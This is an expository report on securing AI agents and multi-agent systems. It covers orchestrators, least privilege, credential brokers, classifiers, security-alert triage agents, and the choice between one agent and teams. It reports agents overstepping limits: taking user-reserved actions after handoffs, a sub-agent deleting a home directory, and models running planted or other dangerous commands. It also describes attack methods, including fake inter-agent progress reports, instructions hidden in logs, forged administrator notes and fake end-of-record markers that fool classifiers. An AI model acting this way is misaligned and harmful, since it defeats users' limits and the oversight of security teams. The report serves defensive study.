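*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks in which separate agents browse the web, read files and run code. In the main test, the user's request led the system to a malicious web page. An attack counted as successful if the system reached the point of running the attacker's program. The researchers tried several versions of the page and the request with up to four models from OpenAI and Google, and ran each combination ten times.

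The attack succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. (The paper's figures for individual models imply higher averages of about 49% to 77%.) Older prompt injections, which gave an agent orders, worked at most 1% of the time in the same systems. The new attack instead imitated the progress and error reports that agents use to coordinate their work. An agent that read the page passed the false report on as its own, and the rest of the system acted on it.

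Refusals by individual agents didn't prevent this. GPT-4o never ran such a program when the user asked for one directly, but systems built on it ran the attacker's program in 58% to 90% of the main tests. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. Another agent then wrote some, with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it.

These were 2024 models, so the rates may not apply to current ones. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) found the same weakness in a test designed to isolate trust between agents. Every model tested carried out a malicious request when it came from another agent. The models seemed to apply different standards to other agents than to people or outside content.

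Triedman and his co-authors designed their attacks to exploit communication between agents, unlike the recycled emails that rarely got past Cheng and Tsao's split.

### The orchestrator

Many of these systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the task and assigns the parts to others. It may have no dangerous tools itself, but it can call every agent that has them. If the office assistant were split into five specialists under an orchestrator, the orchestrator could still bring about anything the twelve entitlements allow. In Miller and colleagues' terms, it would have few permissions but nearly all the authority. An attacker who fooled it with a false report from one specialist could then use the others.

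Orchestrators can also lose the user's limits without an attacker. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, gave agents 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user reserved some actions. For example, the user might ask for a batch of payments to be prepared but not issued. The agents had the tools to do both. These are the averages for five models:

| Arrangement | Completed the required work | Took a reserved action |
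|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Agents working as equals | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Three levels of supervisors | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The supervisors made the agents more productive but also much more likely to overstep. Adding more agents of equal rank had no such effect, so the number of agents doesn't explain the increase. Of the limits that were lost, more than 70% disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task for the other agents. Deeper hierarchies also involved more handoffs and more access to tools, so the test can't show how much depth alone contributed.

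Like Lemkin's freeze on changes to his app, these limits were only instructions. A worker without the tool for issuing payments couldn't have broken them.

Dividing a task can also hide its purpose from the agents that carry it out, and an agent told only to click a button has little reason to refuse. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studied malicious users rather than planted instructions. A single browser agent using GPT-4o completed 10 of 100 harmful tasks, while teams with an orchestrator and two to four specialists for actions such as clicking and typing completed 27 to 38. The single agent refused 75 of the tasks at the planning stage, and the teams refused 40 to 45.

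An orchestrator with just one worker completed only 3 to 5 of the harmful tasks, so adding an orchestrator doesn't always make misuse easier. Hagag and colleagues found no design that was safest in every setting.

### Sub-agents with too much access

An orchestrator often creates sub-agents during a task, and their access must be decided at that point. Copying the user's or the main agent's access is easiest, but it violates least privilege. A sub-agent limited to its own account may be unable to do its job. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that no widely deployed authorisation system fully solves this problem.

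Xu and colleagues describe a July 2026 case in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to clean up one project directory. A sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised.

Copied access is common in programming agents. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the project, and works out which participants could bring about each one in Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. An agent scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute. Its overall score is the average.

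In the Codex mode that asks the user for approval, the main agent could achieve 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user. It scored (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.76, and so did its sub-agents. In OpenCode, even the sub-agent for exploring code could achieve 537 outcomes alone, as many as the main agent. Gemini CLI limited some sub-agents more than others. Its general sub-agent matched the main agent in most modes, but its investigator scored at most 0.12 and its help agent scored 0.

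The scores show what was possible in particular versions of these products, not how often it happened. Chen and colleagues distinguish two designs that look much the same in a diagram of a system with many agents. One copies authority, which gives an attacker more agents to hijack, and the other divides it so that several participants must act together.

### Components built on the same model

Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a sensitive action needs two approvals works best if the approvers don't make the same mistakes. Suppose a planted text has a 3% chance of hijacking each of two approving agents. If their failures are independent, it hijacks both 0.09% of the time. If both agents use the same model and fail because of the same flaw, the figure could be as high as 3%.

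The evidence that mixing models helps is weak. Triedman and colleagues tested four combinations in CrewAI with a malicious web page.

| Orchestrator | Other agents | Ran the attacker's program | Sent out private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 62% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 43% | 3% |

The mixed teams ran the program less often than the others, but they leaked data more often than the team that used only GPT-4o mini. These models come from the same company and may share many weaknesses, so a more varied team might do better.

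Mixing models can also make a team more likely to break the user's limits. In the office tasks, Xu and colleagues found that teams using only GPT-5.6 Sol under a supervisor took a reserved action in 1.0% of tasks, and teams using only the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano did so in about 9.4%. Teams with Sol supervising Nano workers did so in 24.9%. Sol often omitted the user's limits when it passed on a task. Sol workers mostly avoided reserved actions anyway, but Nano workers didn't.

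Separation can limit the damage even when the same text hijacks every agent. Suppose one planted instruction hijacks both support agents, but tickets can contain only a customer number and a problem type. The records agent still can't pass on a customer's record, and neither agent can make a payment. This protection holds even if the models fail together, as long as the ticket system and access checks work.

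Chen and colleagues found that in both Codex and OpenCode, an agent could avoid some of the checks that should have sent a command for approval. Codex also had a sandbox, so deleting files outside the project still required approval. OpenCode had no sandbox around commands, so a single agent could delete those files on its own.

A second model that reviews the first one's actions is a weaker safeguard, because it helps only if it notices what the first model missed. In Gemini CLI's most permissive mode, adding a model reviewer raised the average number of participants needed for an outcome from 1.01 to 1.99. That count includes the reviewer even if the same text would fool both models.

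### Checking agents as a group

A company can calculate the agents' combined permissions before switching them on, as Parisel proposes, and remove connections that no task needs. It can also forbid particular combinations of actions. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), an agent that delegates work can only narrow the permissions it passes on, as with the delegation tokens described earlier, and its helper inherits every forbidden combination that applies to either of them. A rule against combining reading customer records with sending mail would therefore still apply when the task passes to another agent. The rules cover types of action, so they are only as precise as the types the company defines.

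The system also has to keep track of what the user allowed. In one of two methods that Xu and colleagues compared, each agent passed a policy to the next and could narrow it but not widen it. This eliminated the reserved actions, but agents narrowed the policy so much that it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required. The share of tasks completed fell by up to 36.3 percentage points.

The other method checked every call against a policy that was based on the user's original request and kept outside the team. It blocked at most 3.5% of the required calls. It reduced reserved actions with every model but didn't eliminate them, partly because the test automatically approved every call that should have gone to the user for confirmation.

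Agents can also check each other's messages. In one test from *To trust or not to trust* (2025), this reduced an attack's success rate from 90.3% to 1.8%. The system also removed any agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries looked malicious. That works against an agent that is always malicious, but an agent hijacked for one message in 20 would reach only 5%, well below the threshold.

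Unlike these checks, information-flow control tracks the data itself, using tags like CaMeL's. In a team of agents, the simplest rule is that anything an agent writes inherits the tags of everything it has read. Every support ticket would then count as customer data, and the mail agent could send almost nothing based on one. A useful system needs a rule for removing the tag, for example when a ticket contains only a customer number and a problem type.

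Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, tested a more specific check that looks for particular protected items. They divided each item among several agents' messages, as if one agent sent the first half of an access code and another sent the second. Checking each message separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while checking the messages together let through none. Both methods allowed 459 of the 480 permitted actions that the tasks required, so checking the messages together stopped the forbidden actions without blocking more of the permitted ones.

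The researchers constructed these fragments to test the mechanism, so 413 of 480 isn't an estimate of how often such leaks occur. When models wrote the messages, a team reassembled a forbidden item in 3 of 60 cases, and the combined check blocked all three. The same teams completed the permitted action in 15 of the 60 cases, mostly because the models failed to put the pieces together or finish the task.

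The combined check also depends on linking the pieces that belong together. In teams of 16 agents with an item divided among 15 of them, the system failed to link the pieces in 19 of 168 cases, even though every piece was available, and it let the actions proceed. Zhang and colleagues could have blocked actions in such cases, but that would also have stopped any legitimate action whose data the system couldn't trace.

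## Which security functions should be left to fixed code or narrow models?

Every limit on an agent or team of agents depends on a component that keeps working after an attacker takes control of the agents. Anderson's panel gave this job to the reference monitor and wanted it small enough to test completely. Developers today can build such a component from fixed code, a small model trained for one task, or another general model.

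### Six single-function components

| Component | Its job | What it must never be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Permission checker | Allow or block each tool call according to a policy | Change the policy, or take instructions from the call it is checking |
| Credential broker | Add a password or token to the agent's request | Show the secret to the agent, or send it to the wrong service |
| Outbound network proxy | Pass or block the agent's connections to other computers | Open a connection that its rules don't allow |
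| Content classifier | Label text, for example as a likely prompt injection | Use tools, or permit something a fixed rule forbids |
| Log writer | Record each action and its result | Edit or delete an earlier record |
| Hardware key store | Sign or decrypt data with a key held in a chip | Release the key |

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a permission checker that uses fixed code. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes how tool calls go through a gateway that can inspect their details and apply a written policy. A model may help draft the policy, but fixed code makes each decision, so nobody can change the outcome by persuading a model. Microsoft blocks agent identities from receiving certain high-risk permissions, whatever the task.

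A credential broker addresses the risk that an agent will find a powerful token in a file, as may have happened at PocketOS. When Anthropic runs Claude's code in a sandbox, setup software uses the code repository's token to copy the repository and configure the connection, so the agent can upload changes without handling the token. Tokens for other tools stay in a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy adds them to the agent's requests. According to Pluto Security, a security firm, developers can put secrets into this vault but can't read them back. Anthropic had considered issuing narrower tokens instead, but that relies on a guess about what an increasingly capable model can't do with them.

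The broker keeps the agent from learning the secret, but not from misusing it. If a broker had added the Railway token to any request the agent made, PocketOS would still have lost its database. Similarly, a hardware key store, like OpenSSH's monitor, gives out signatures but never the key, and it will sign a fraudulent payment if authorized software requests it. But an attacker can't copy the key and keep using it elsewhere after the company shuts the agent off, as the thieves did with Drift's tokens.

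Network proxies have a similar weakness, because approving an address permits everything that can be done there. jc-aiwiki, summarising a post by Anthropic, describes how data left a sandbox through Anthropic's own address, which was on the proxy's approved list. Anyone with an account can send data to that address, so the attacker only needed a key to a different account. Anthropic's fix was a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the sandbox's own session token. The proxy also has to be switched on, and Pluto Security found that Anthropic's hosted agents have unrestricted internet access by default.

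The log writer has to be out of the agent's reach for the same reason, according to AWS, that companies don't let employees edit their own audit records. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an append-only record of every model call, tool call and result, kept separate from the sandbox where the agent runs code. Investigators can trust such a record to be complete, but it may contain text that an attacker wrote, which matters if another model reads it later.

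### Narrow ability and narrow permission

Least privilege limits what a component may access, but not how cleverly it can use that access. Delegation Risk Framework's *The Family of "Least X" Principles* argues that developers should limit ability as well. It ranks types of component by how general they are, starting with fixed rules, then other conventional algorithms, models trained for one task, and finally general models and systems that learn by trial and error. It recommends the least general type that can do the job. For example, it recommends a parser rather than a general model for detecting database commands that an attacker has tampered with. It accepts a general model for proposing research ideas, because that model can't carry them out.

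Fixed rules suit permission checks partly because they have a limited number of conditions, so developers can test them all or sometimes prove that the code is correct. A general model told to answer only "allow" or "block" still accepts any text in any language, and developers can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

A narrow model also limits what an attacker can gain. A classifier that outputs only a score can't write a program or plan a theft, however its input is worded. An attacker might get a general model in the same job to do either, which is dangerous if its output reaches anything that would act on it.

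The framework offers these as arguments and reports no experiments. It also uses a model's size as a rough sign of how general it is, which can mislead because even a small chat model can attempt thousands of different jobs.

Restricting a model to one job doesn't guarantee that it does the job correctly. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o mini label records of computer activity as benign, suspicious or malicious. They planted a note in the attack records, supposedly from an administrator, approving the activity. With the records' fields marked as untrusted data, the model labelled 15% of these attacks benign. When they also restricted its output to the three labels, it labelled 33% benign. The note could only affect which label the model chose, but a benign label was all the attacker needed.

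### What rules and classifiers miss

Fixed rules apply to an action's form, not its purpose. A rule that rejects database commands containing "DROP TABLE", the framework's example of a safe component, would still allow a command that deletes every row but keeps the table. Pandey and Bhujang tested a filter that removed suspicious phrases before the model read the records. When attackers planted a fake end-of-record marker to distort a summary, the filter cut their success rate from 75% to 27%. It didn't help against forged administrator's notes, which the model labelled benign in 22% of attacks with the filter and 15% without it.

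Classifiers are supposed to fill this gap by recognising what a text is meant to do. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested several on 32 malicious instructions hidden in realistic cloud logs and error reports. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI also caught one, but it flagged a harmless record too. Amazon's guardrail didn't inspect the results of tool calls, so it couldn't catch any. The classifiers did detect the same instructions when Shah removed the surrounding log text.

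Shah wrote these attacks once and didn't adjust them to any classifier, so defeating the classifiers took little effort. Shah also cites 2025 work in which Zhan and colleagues did adjust their attacks to the defences and got past all eight they tested.

A dangerous command was easier to recognise than the text that led to it. A command that gives an account administrator rights looks much the same whether a plausible incident report or a crude order prompted it. This favours putting a fixed rule on the action and using the classifier as an extra filter on the text, which is how AWS combines them. If the classifier then misses an attack, the company is no worse off than it would be without a classifier, as long as nobody has loosened the rule because the classifier is there.

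People struggle to manage large sets of fixed rules, and AWS suggests that specialised agents might eventually replace some of these rules if experience and testing show that the agents make better decisions.

### A checker that is right 99% of the time

When a model makes security decisions, it becomes part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with a hardware feature that marks areas of memory as data so that the processor never runs their contents as a program. Engineers could hardly have built the other defences that rely on this feature if it had worked only most of the time.

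Suppose a checker blocks 99% of forbidden requests and an attacker makes 100 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

The attacker has a better than even chance of success after 69 attempts. With a checker that is right 99.9% of the time, it takes 693 attempts, which is not many for automated software.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower or much higher than 63%. If a model always gives the same answer to the same text, repeating a failed attack 100 times achieves nothing. In Shah's tests, GPT-4o resisted one crude instruction in all five trials but obeyed another, which cited a fake company procedure, every time. A checker's 1% failure rate may likewise come from particular texts that nearly always fool it. An attacker who finds one can reuse it against every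 company with the same checker.

Attackers also learn from failed attempts. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that small changes to an input can shift a model's answer, and that software can efficiently search for harmless-looking changes that get a request through. The chance of success then rises with each attempt. An attacker with a copy of the checker can do the whole search in private and make only one attempt on the real system.

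Defenders can make retries harder with another fixed rule, such as suspending an agent after three blocked requests. If attempts are independent, an attacker then has only a 3% chance of success. The rule does nothing against an attacker who has practised elsewhere, and a malicious user could trigger it to stop the agent working.

An attacker can exploit a gap in fixed code every time too, as with the approved address. But once developers close the gap, it stays closed, and they can check that it has. AWS says it has mathematically verified key parts of Firecracker, the software that isolates its agents from each other. Nobody can mathematically verify a language model's judgement, and Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on one. They suggest checking a model's decisions against information from other sources. SkillFence, for example, uses a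 person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant that has misunderstood a request.

An imperfect checker protects better against accidents than against attacks, because an agent that makes an honest mistake isn't looking for gaps in the checker. Anthropic's automated reviewer, which blocked most of the dangerous commands in its test, could therefore prevent most accidents and still be weak protection against a determined attacker. Its protection against an agent that tries another route after every refusal would be somewhere in between.

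### Agents that read attackers' logs

Security operations centres are a hard test of these ideas. Their analysts watch for attacks on a company's computers. Detection software sends them alerts, most of which are false alarms, and they triage these by deciding which to close and which to investigate. Several companies now sell AI agents for this work.

The agents have to read logs, and attackers can write part of what those logs contain. The record of a failed login includes whatever user name the attacker typed, and the record of a web request includes the requested address. An attacker can therefore place instructions where the agents will read them without breaking into anything.

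If an agent can isolate a computer from the network or disable an account, an attacker who hijacks it could lock out the people trying to stop the attack. False evidence might be enough, without any planted instruction. For example, hundreds of failed logins under an administrator's name could lead the agent to disable that administrator's account.

Vendors differ in how much access they give. Microsoft lists the exact permissions its alert triage agent needs: reading security data, managing alerts and, if it handles phishing reports, reading email. None of these lets it isolate a machine or disable an account. A company can undo this restriction by running the agent under an existing employee's account.

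Palo Alto Networks' *Manage Cortex AgentiX agents* describes agents with broader powers. If a user has permission to isolate a computer, an agent that the user creates can do so too, and one of the ready-made agents both investigates computers and contains attacks on them. As a safeguard, the user must confirm each sensitive action. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) explains that Google uses agents to gather and interpret evidence and combines them with fixed procedures for containment.

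LogJack shows what can happen when an agent reads logs and can also run any command. Shah gave eight models tools for investigating and fixing problems on Amazon's cloud, and intercepted their commands so that nothing actually ran. The planted instructions looked like ordinary repair steps. Each model faced all 32 of them five times. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Tried the planted command | Tried any dangerous command | Tried the planted command when told not to fix anything |
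|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Several of these models were already old when Shah ran the test in April 2026, and the best result is encouraging. But Sonnet, which never tried the planted command, still tried other dangerous commands in almost a fifth of the trials, though none when the logs were harmless. Llama tried dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs and Opus in 18%, so both were a risk even without an attacker. Shah's software identified dangerous commands by matching patterns, which is a rough method.

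Shah recommends read-only tools, but an agent limited to these can still mislead the people who rely on it. Pandey and Bhujang gave their model no tools at all. On average across all attacks and tasks, the model suppressed or played down the attack in 26.6% of cases with no defence and in 11.8% with the strongest one. Summaries were the most vulnerable. A fake end-of-record marker followed by a benign verdict distorted 96% of them with no defence and 38% with the strongest. The old attack of telling the model to ignore its instructions never changed a label. These figures come from one small model and invented logs, so they are a poor guide to current products. They may also understate the risk, because the attacks were not adapted to the defences.

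Closing alerts is a powerful permission for a triage agent, because an attacker who can get the right alert closed doesn't need the agent to disable anything. Microsoft's agent has this permission because its purpose is to close false alarms.

### The case for general models in triage

General models are attractive here because rules produce the false alarms. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an employee's account logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes. This could have been an attacker's script or a mail program reconnecting. To decide, someone has to notice that every login succeeded, that all came from one computer inside the company, and that nothing else links the account to an attack.

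The best evidence that agents help comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which 167 professional analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. When Microsoft's agent cleared the harmless ones, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The improvement would have been about threefold if the agent had made a more realistic number of mistakes and more of the emails had been malicious. Most of the gain came from analysts not having to look at emails the agent had cleared. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial used ordinary reported emails, not emails designed to fool the agent.

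Agents can also be highly accurate. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. The paper gives human analysts' rates as 85–90% and 70–80% respectively, but those figures come from general operational data, not the same cases.

How many attacks an AI system misses depends heavily on the design around the model. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, all using GPT-4.1, and every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Their own system, AIDA, missed 3.1%. In AIDA, one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. None of these agents can access the log system directly. A component without a language model runs their searches and writes the results to an append-only record.

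The division of roles may not explain the improvement. On a sample of 300 alerts, AIDA scored 0.952 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. The proposing agent scored 0.917 without the other two agents, and the gap could be due to chance. AIDA's performance also depends heavily on the model it uses. With Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, it did as well as with GPT-4.1, but with the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B its score fell to 0.098.

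A simple rule would have beaten AIDA on the full set. Two kinds of web-server alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating those two and closing everything else would have missed five attacks and raised no false alarms, while AIDA missed seven attacks and raised 12 false alarms. Nobody could have known in advance that this rule would work, and on most networks a broken link can set off the same alerts. AIDA also did well on a second simulated network with different attacks. But the comparison shows why a test of general agents should include a fixed rule fitted to the same data.

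*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compared a model with fixed rules in a test of only six alerts. The rules caught three quarters of the attacks, and the model caught all of them. Small models trained on analysts' past decisions are another option. *CORTEX* (2025) cites one such system, AACT, as automatically closing harmless alerts while missing few attacks.

Fixed code can also limit when a general model may close an alert. The five designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. Together they closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of these were attacks. A rule that sent such cases to a person would have required between five and six reviews for each attack it recovered.

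Reviewers may do better if they don't know what the agent concluded. In Bono's trial, when the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. Bono takes this as a reason not to have people review cleared emails, but it is at least as good a reason to have them check a random sample with the verdict hidden.

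## What does narrowing cost, and when is a broader agent better?

Dividing an agent takes work and can stop it from doing something useful. Companies that sell agent platforms give conflicting advice about when to divide one, and Microsoft's teams don't quite agree.

### What suppliers and governments advise

*Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, warns against the "everything agent", which has many tools, broad permissions and loosely defined responsibilities. It recommends building agents like microservices, the small separate programs that make up many large websites. Each agent gets a narrow job, its own identity and permissions that start at zero. Ordinary code determines when a person must review an action, because an attacker might persuade a model not to request a review.

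AWS's *AGENTREL01-BP03 Design specialized agents following actor model principles* recommends giving each agent one "atomic" function and splitting any agent whose job can't be described in a sentence without the word "and". According to the companion page, *AGENTREL02-BP01 Design agents for specific and atomic tasks*, a model's output is unpredictable, so a narrow job limits what the unpredictability can affect and makes the agent easier to test. AWS rates the risk of ignoring this advice as medium. The "and" test depends heavily on wording, though. "Pays suppliers' invoices" passes, but the job involves reading mail, checking purchase records and moving money.

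Microsoft's December 2025 guidance for Azure cloud customers, *Single agent or multiple agents*, advises most companies to test a single agent first. It makes exceptions where the work crosses a security or compliance boundary, where several teams are responsible for different parts, or where the company expects the system to grow, especially beyond three to five functions. Having a planner, a reviewer and an executor isn't enough reason to build three agents, since one agent can switch between these roles.

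The two Microsoft documents are compatible if the first agent has a narrow job, but they conflict when a company wants one agent for everything. The Azure guidance acknowledges that such an agent makes least privilege harder because it needs permissions for every possible action. In an August post for developers, Microsoft (2025) had claimed that a single general agent "fundamentally breaks down" in modern enterprise workflows.

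Security bodies focus more on what agents can do than on how many there are. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included identity and privilege abuse in its top ten risks for agents. According to the security firm Aikido, the list also introduces "least agency", giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This limits what the agent may decide alone as well as what it can access.

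The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partner agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk work and not giving them broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. ASD (2026) recommends introducing agents incrementally. In August 2026 it also advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk work. NIST was still asking companies and researchers how to apply least privilege to agents.

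None of these documents is legally binding by itself, but Microsoft's compliance exception refers to regulations and policies that already require companies to keep some data or duties apart.

### What each extra agent adds

A company that splits its office assistant into five specialists and an orchestrator has six identities to manage instead of one, each with credentials to protect and permissions to review. It also has five connections to secure if the specialists communicate only through the orchestrator, or 15 if any two agents can exchange messages.

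Teams of agents also need more steps than a single agent to do the same work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, while a team under an orchestrator took 27.7. Teams that combined an orchestrator with direct messages between the other agents took 44.3.

Some of this extra work makes up for lost context. A single agent can use its whole history, but agents in a team have to pass each other summaries, which may omit something that matters later.

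Companies can avoid much of this overhead when they divide work among agents only to organise it. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) replaced teams of three or four agents with one agent that did all their jobs in a single response. The single agent used 54% less text on average and took half the time. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school mathematics and rose from 84% to 88% on questions that required several facts. A third test, of programming, checked only that the code was syntactically valid. The model was GPT-4o mini, which was already old, and the tasks involved no outside systems.

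Li's method works only if all the agents use the same model, can take turns and share everything they have seen, so it doesn't work if an agent has private information. This rules out splits made for security, which are meant to keep the acting agent from seeing what the reading agent has seen. Merging those two agents would save text but remove the protection.

### When teams do better work

Kim and colleagues ran 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These are the average success rates from the 2026 revision of their paper:

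| Work | One agent | Team under an orchestrator | Best of the four kinds of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Teams of agents did much better than a single agent at financial research because the work divides naturally. One agent can read regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third studies the company's operations. Teams did much worse at planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, even though looking up the recipe took no time and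 every agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule for predicting when teams help. In a simplified version of their formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236b, where b is a single agent's success on the task, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when b is about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Adding agents should help when a single agent's success rate is lower than that and hurt when it is higher.

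The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 tests on bug fixing and command-line work, but each test had only 20 tasks. The true threshold could also be well above or below 45%, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155.

A later study, Yang and Shi's *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), tried the rule on customer service and found much worse results for teams. It used about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The team resembles a security split. An orchestrator talks to the customer but has no tools, a database agent makes the changes, and a third agent advises on company policy.

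Yang and Shi gave each team a budget of four times the amount of text that was enough for the single agent in three quarters of its conversations. These are four of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed their basic checks:

| Model and business | One agent succeeded | Team succeeded | Team ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, phone company | 77.3% | 66.0% | 18% |
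| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, shop | 77.3% | 41.3% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, phone company | 91.3% | 10.7% | 68% |

The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations and roughly tied in the other (the first row). The average loss was 28 percentage points. The rule predicted a gain in the two combinations where a single agent was clearly below 45%, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points. The budget explains only part of this. Even in the conversations it finished, Gemini 3 Flash's phone-company team succeeded only a third of the time. When Yang and Shi removed the budget limit in three of the weaker combinations, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as much text.

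Much of the loss may come from a flaw in this particular design. The orchestrator had to order changes to the database without seeing descriptions of the database agent's tools. Only 25% of its orders were carried out exactly as written. It named a nonexistent tool in 13% of orders and got parameter names wrong in 19%, and the database agent refused or diverted 41%. In a small trial, giving the orchestrator the descriptions raised the share carried out as written to 13 of 18, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this change.

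Telling an agent about tools it isn't allowed to use would not weaken security, because reading a tool's description doesn't give the agent permission to use it. Developers who split an agent should hide untrusted text and private data from the parts that don't need them, but hiding how the system works mainly causes mistakes.

The split also didn't measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database. This result counts against dividing an agent to prevent its own errors, at least in this way. It doesn't show whether the split would contain a hijacking, because the customers weren't attackers and Yang and Shi planted no malicious instructions. Kim and colleagues didn't test attacks either. Both studies therefore measure the drawbacks of a split, and only tests with attackers can measure how well it protects a company from them.

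A narrow component can sometimes improve results if it checks an agent's work instead of taking over part of it. Yang and Shi cite 2026 experiments by Kang and colleagues on the same airline tasks, in which a verifier compared the agent's actions with the conversation. With the verifier, the share of tasks an agent got right four times in a row rose by 6 to 12 percentage points.

### The case for one general agent

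An account manager might update a customer's record, check a project plan, combine figures from three spreadsheets and draft a follow-up message. Okta, which sells identity and access controls, gives an example of such work that takes 28 steps across five apps. A general agent can do all of it from one request, which is most of its value. Okta argues that an agent restricted to one system is safe but useless, because the company deploying it has "just rebuilt a single-purpose app with extra steps".

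Replacing a general agent with narrow ones can lose much of the benefit while keeping part of the risk. If the narrow agents can't exchange information, the account manager has to copy it from one to the next, which is the work the general agent was supposed to save. The manager may also copy a planted instruction along with it. If the agents can exchange information, an attacker may be able to combine their permissions.

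Broader access can even make an agent safer. An agent that can read only invoices cannot detect that the goods never arrived or that the supplier cancelled the order. With access to delivery records and correspondence, it might catch a forged invoice that would otherwise look correct.

A company also can't build a narrow agent for a task nobody has thought of. People often turn to a general agent for these tasks, such as finding out why two departments' figures disagree. Users who find the approved tools too limited may also switch to unapproved ones. Okta points to OpenClaw, which appeals to people because it can reach their messages, email and browser. It had more than 150,000 stars on GitHub, and some people bought a separate computer just to run it.

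Okta says it ran 10,000 simulated attack runs and found that agents with access to more services were more useful but easier to attack. Others can't check this result, because Okta's article doesn't explain how the company simulated the attacks or measured usefulness, and its text gives no success rates. The conclusion also favours the products Okta sells.

An assistant that can only read and summarise mail works with one system, yet many people would find it useful, so the choice is less stark than Okta suggests.

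Okta wants a general agent to receive permission for each task rather than unlimited access. The agent could then use the customer database and the payroll system in the same job, but couldn't export customer data on instructions in an email attachment. Okta says the technology for this exists, and systems like Progent can change permissions for each task with little loss of ordinary work. But telling whether an action came from the user's request or from an attachment is much harder, and the systems that track this, such as CaMeL, have often blocked a lot of legitimate work.

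The arguments for generality support having one agent that can do many kinds of work, but not giving it all its permissions at the same time. For example, an agent that investigates a disagreement between two departments needs to read both departments' records, but it doesn't need permission to make payments while it reads them.

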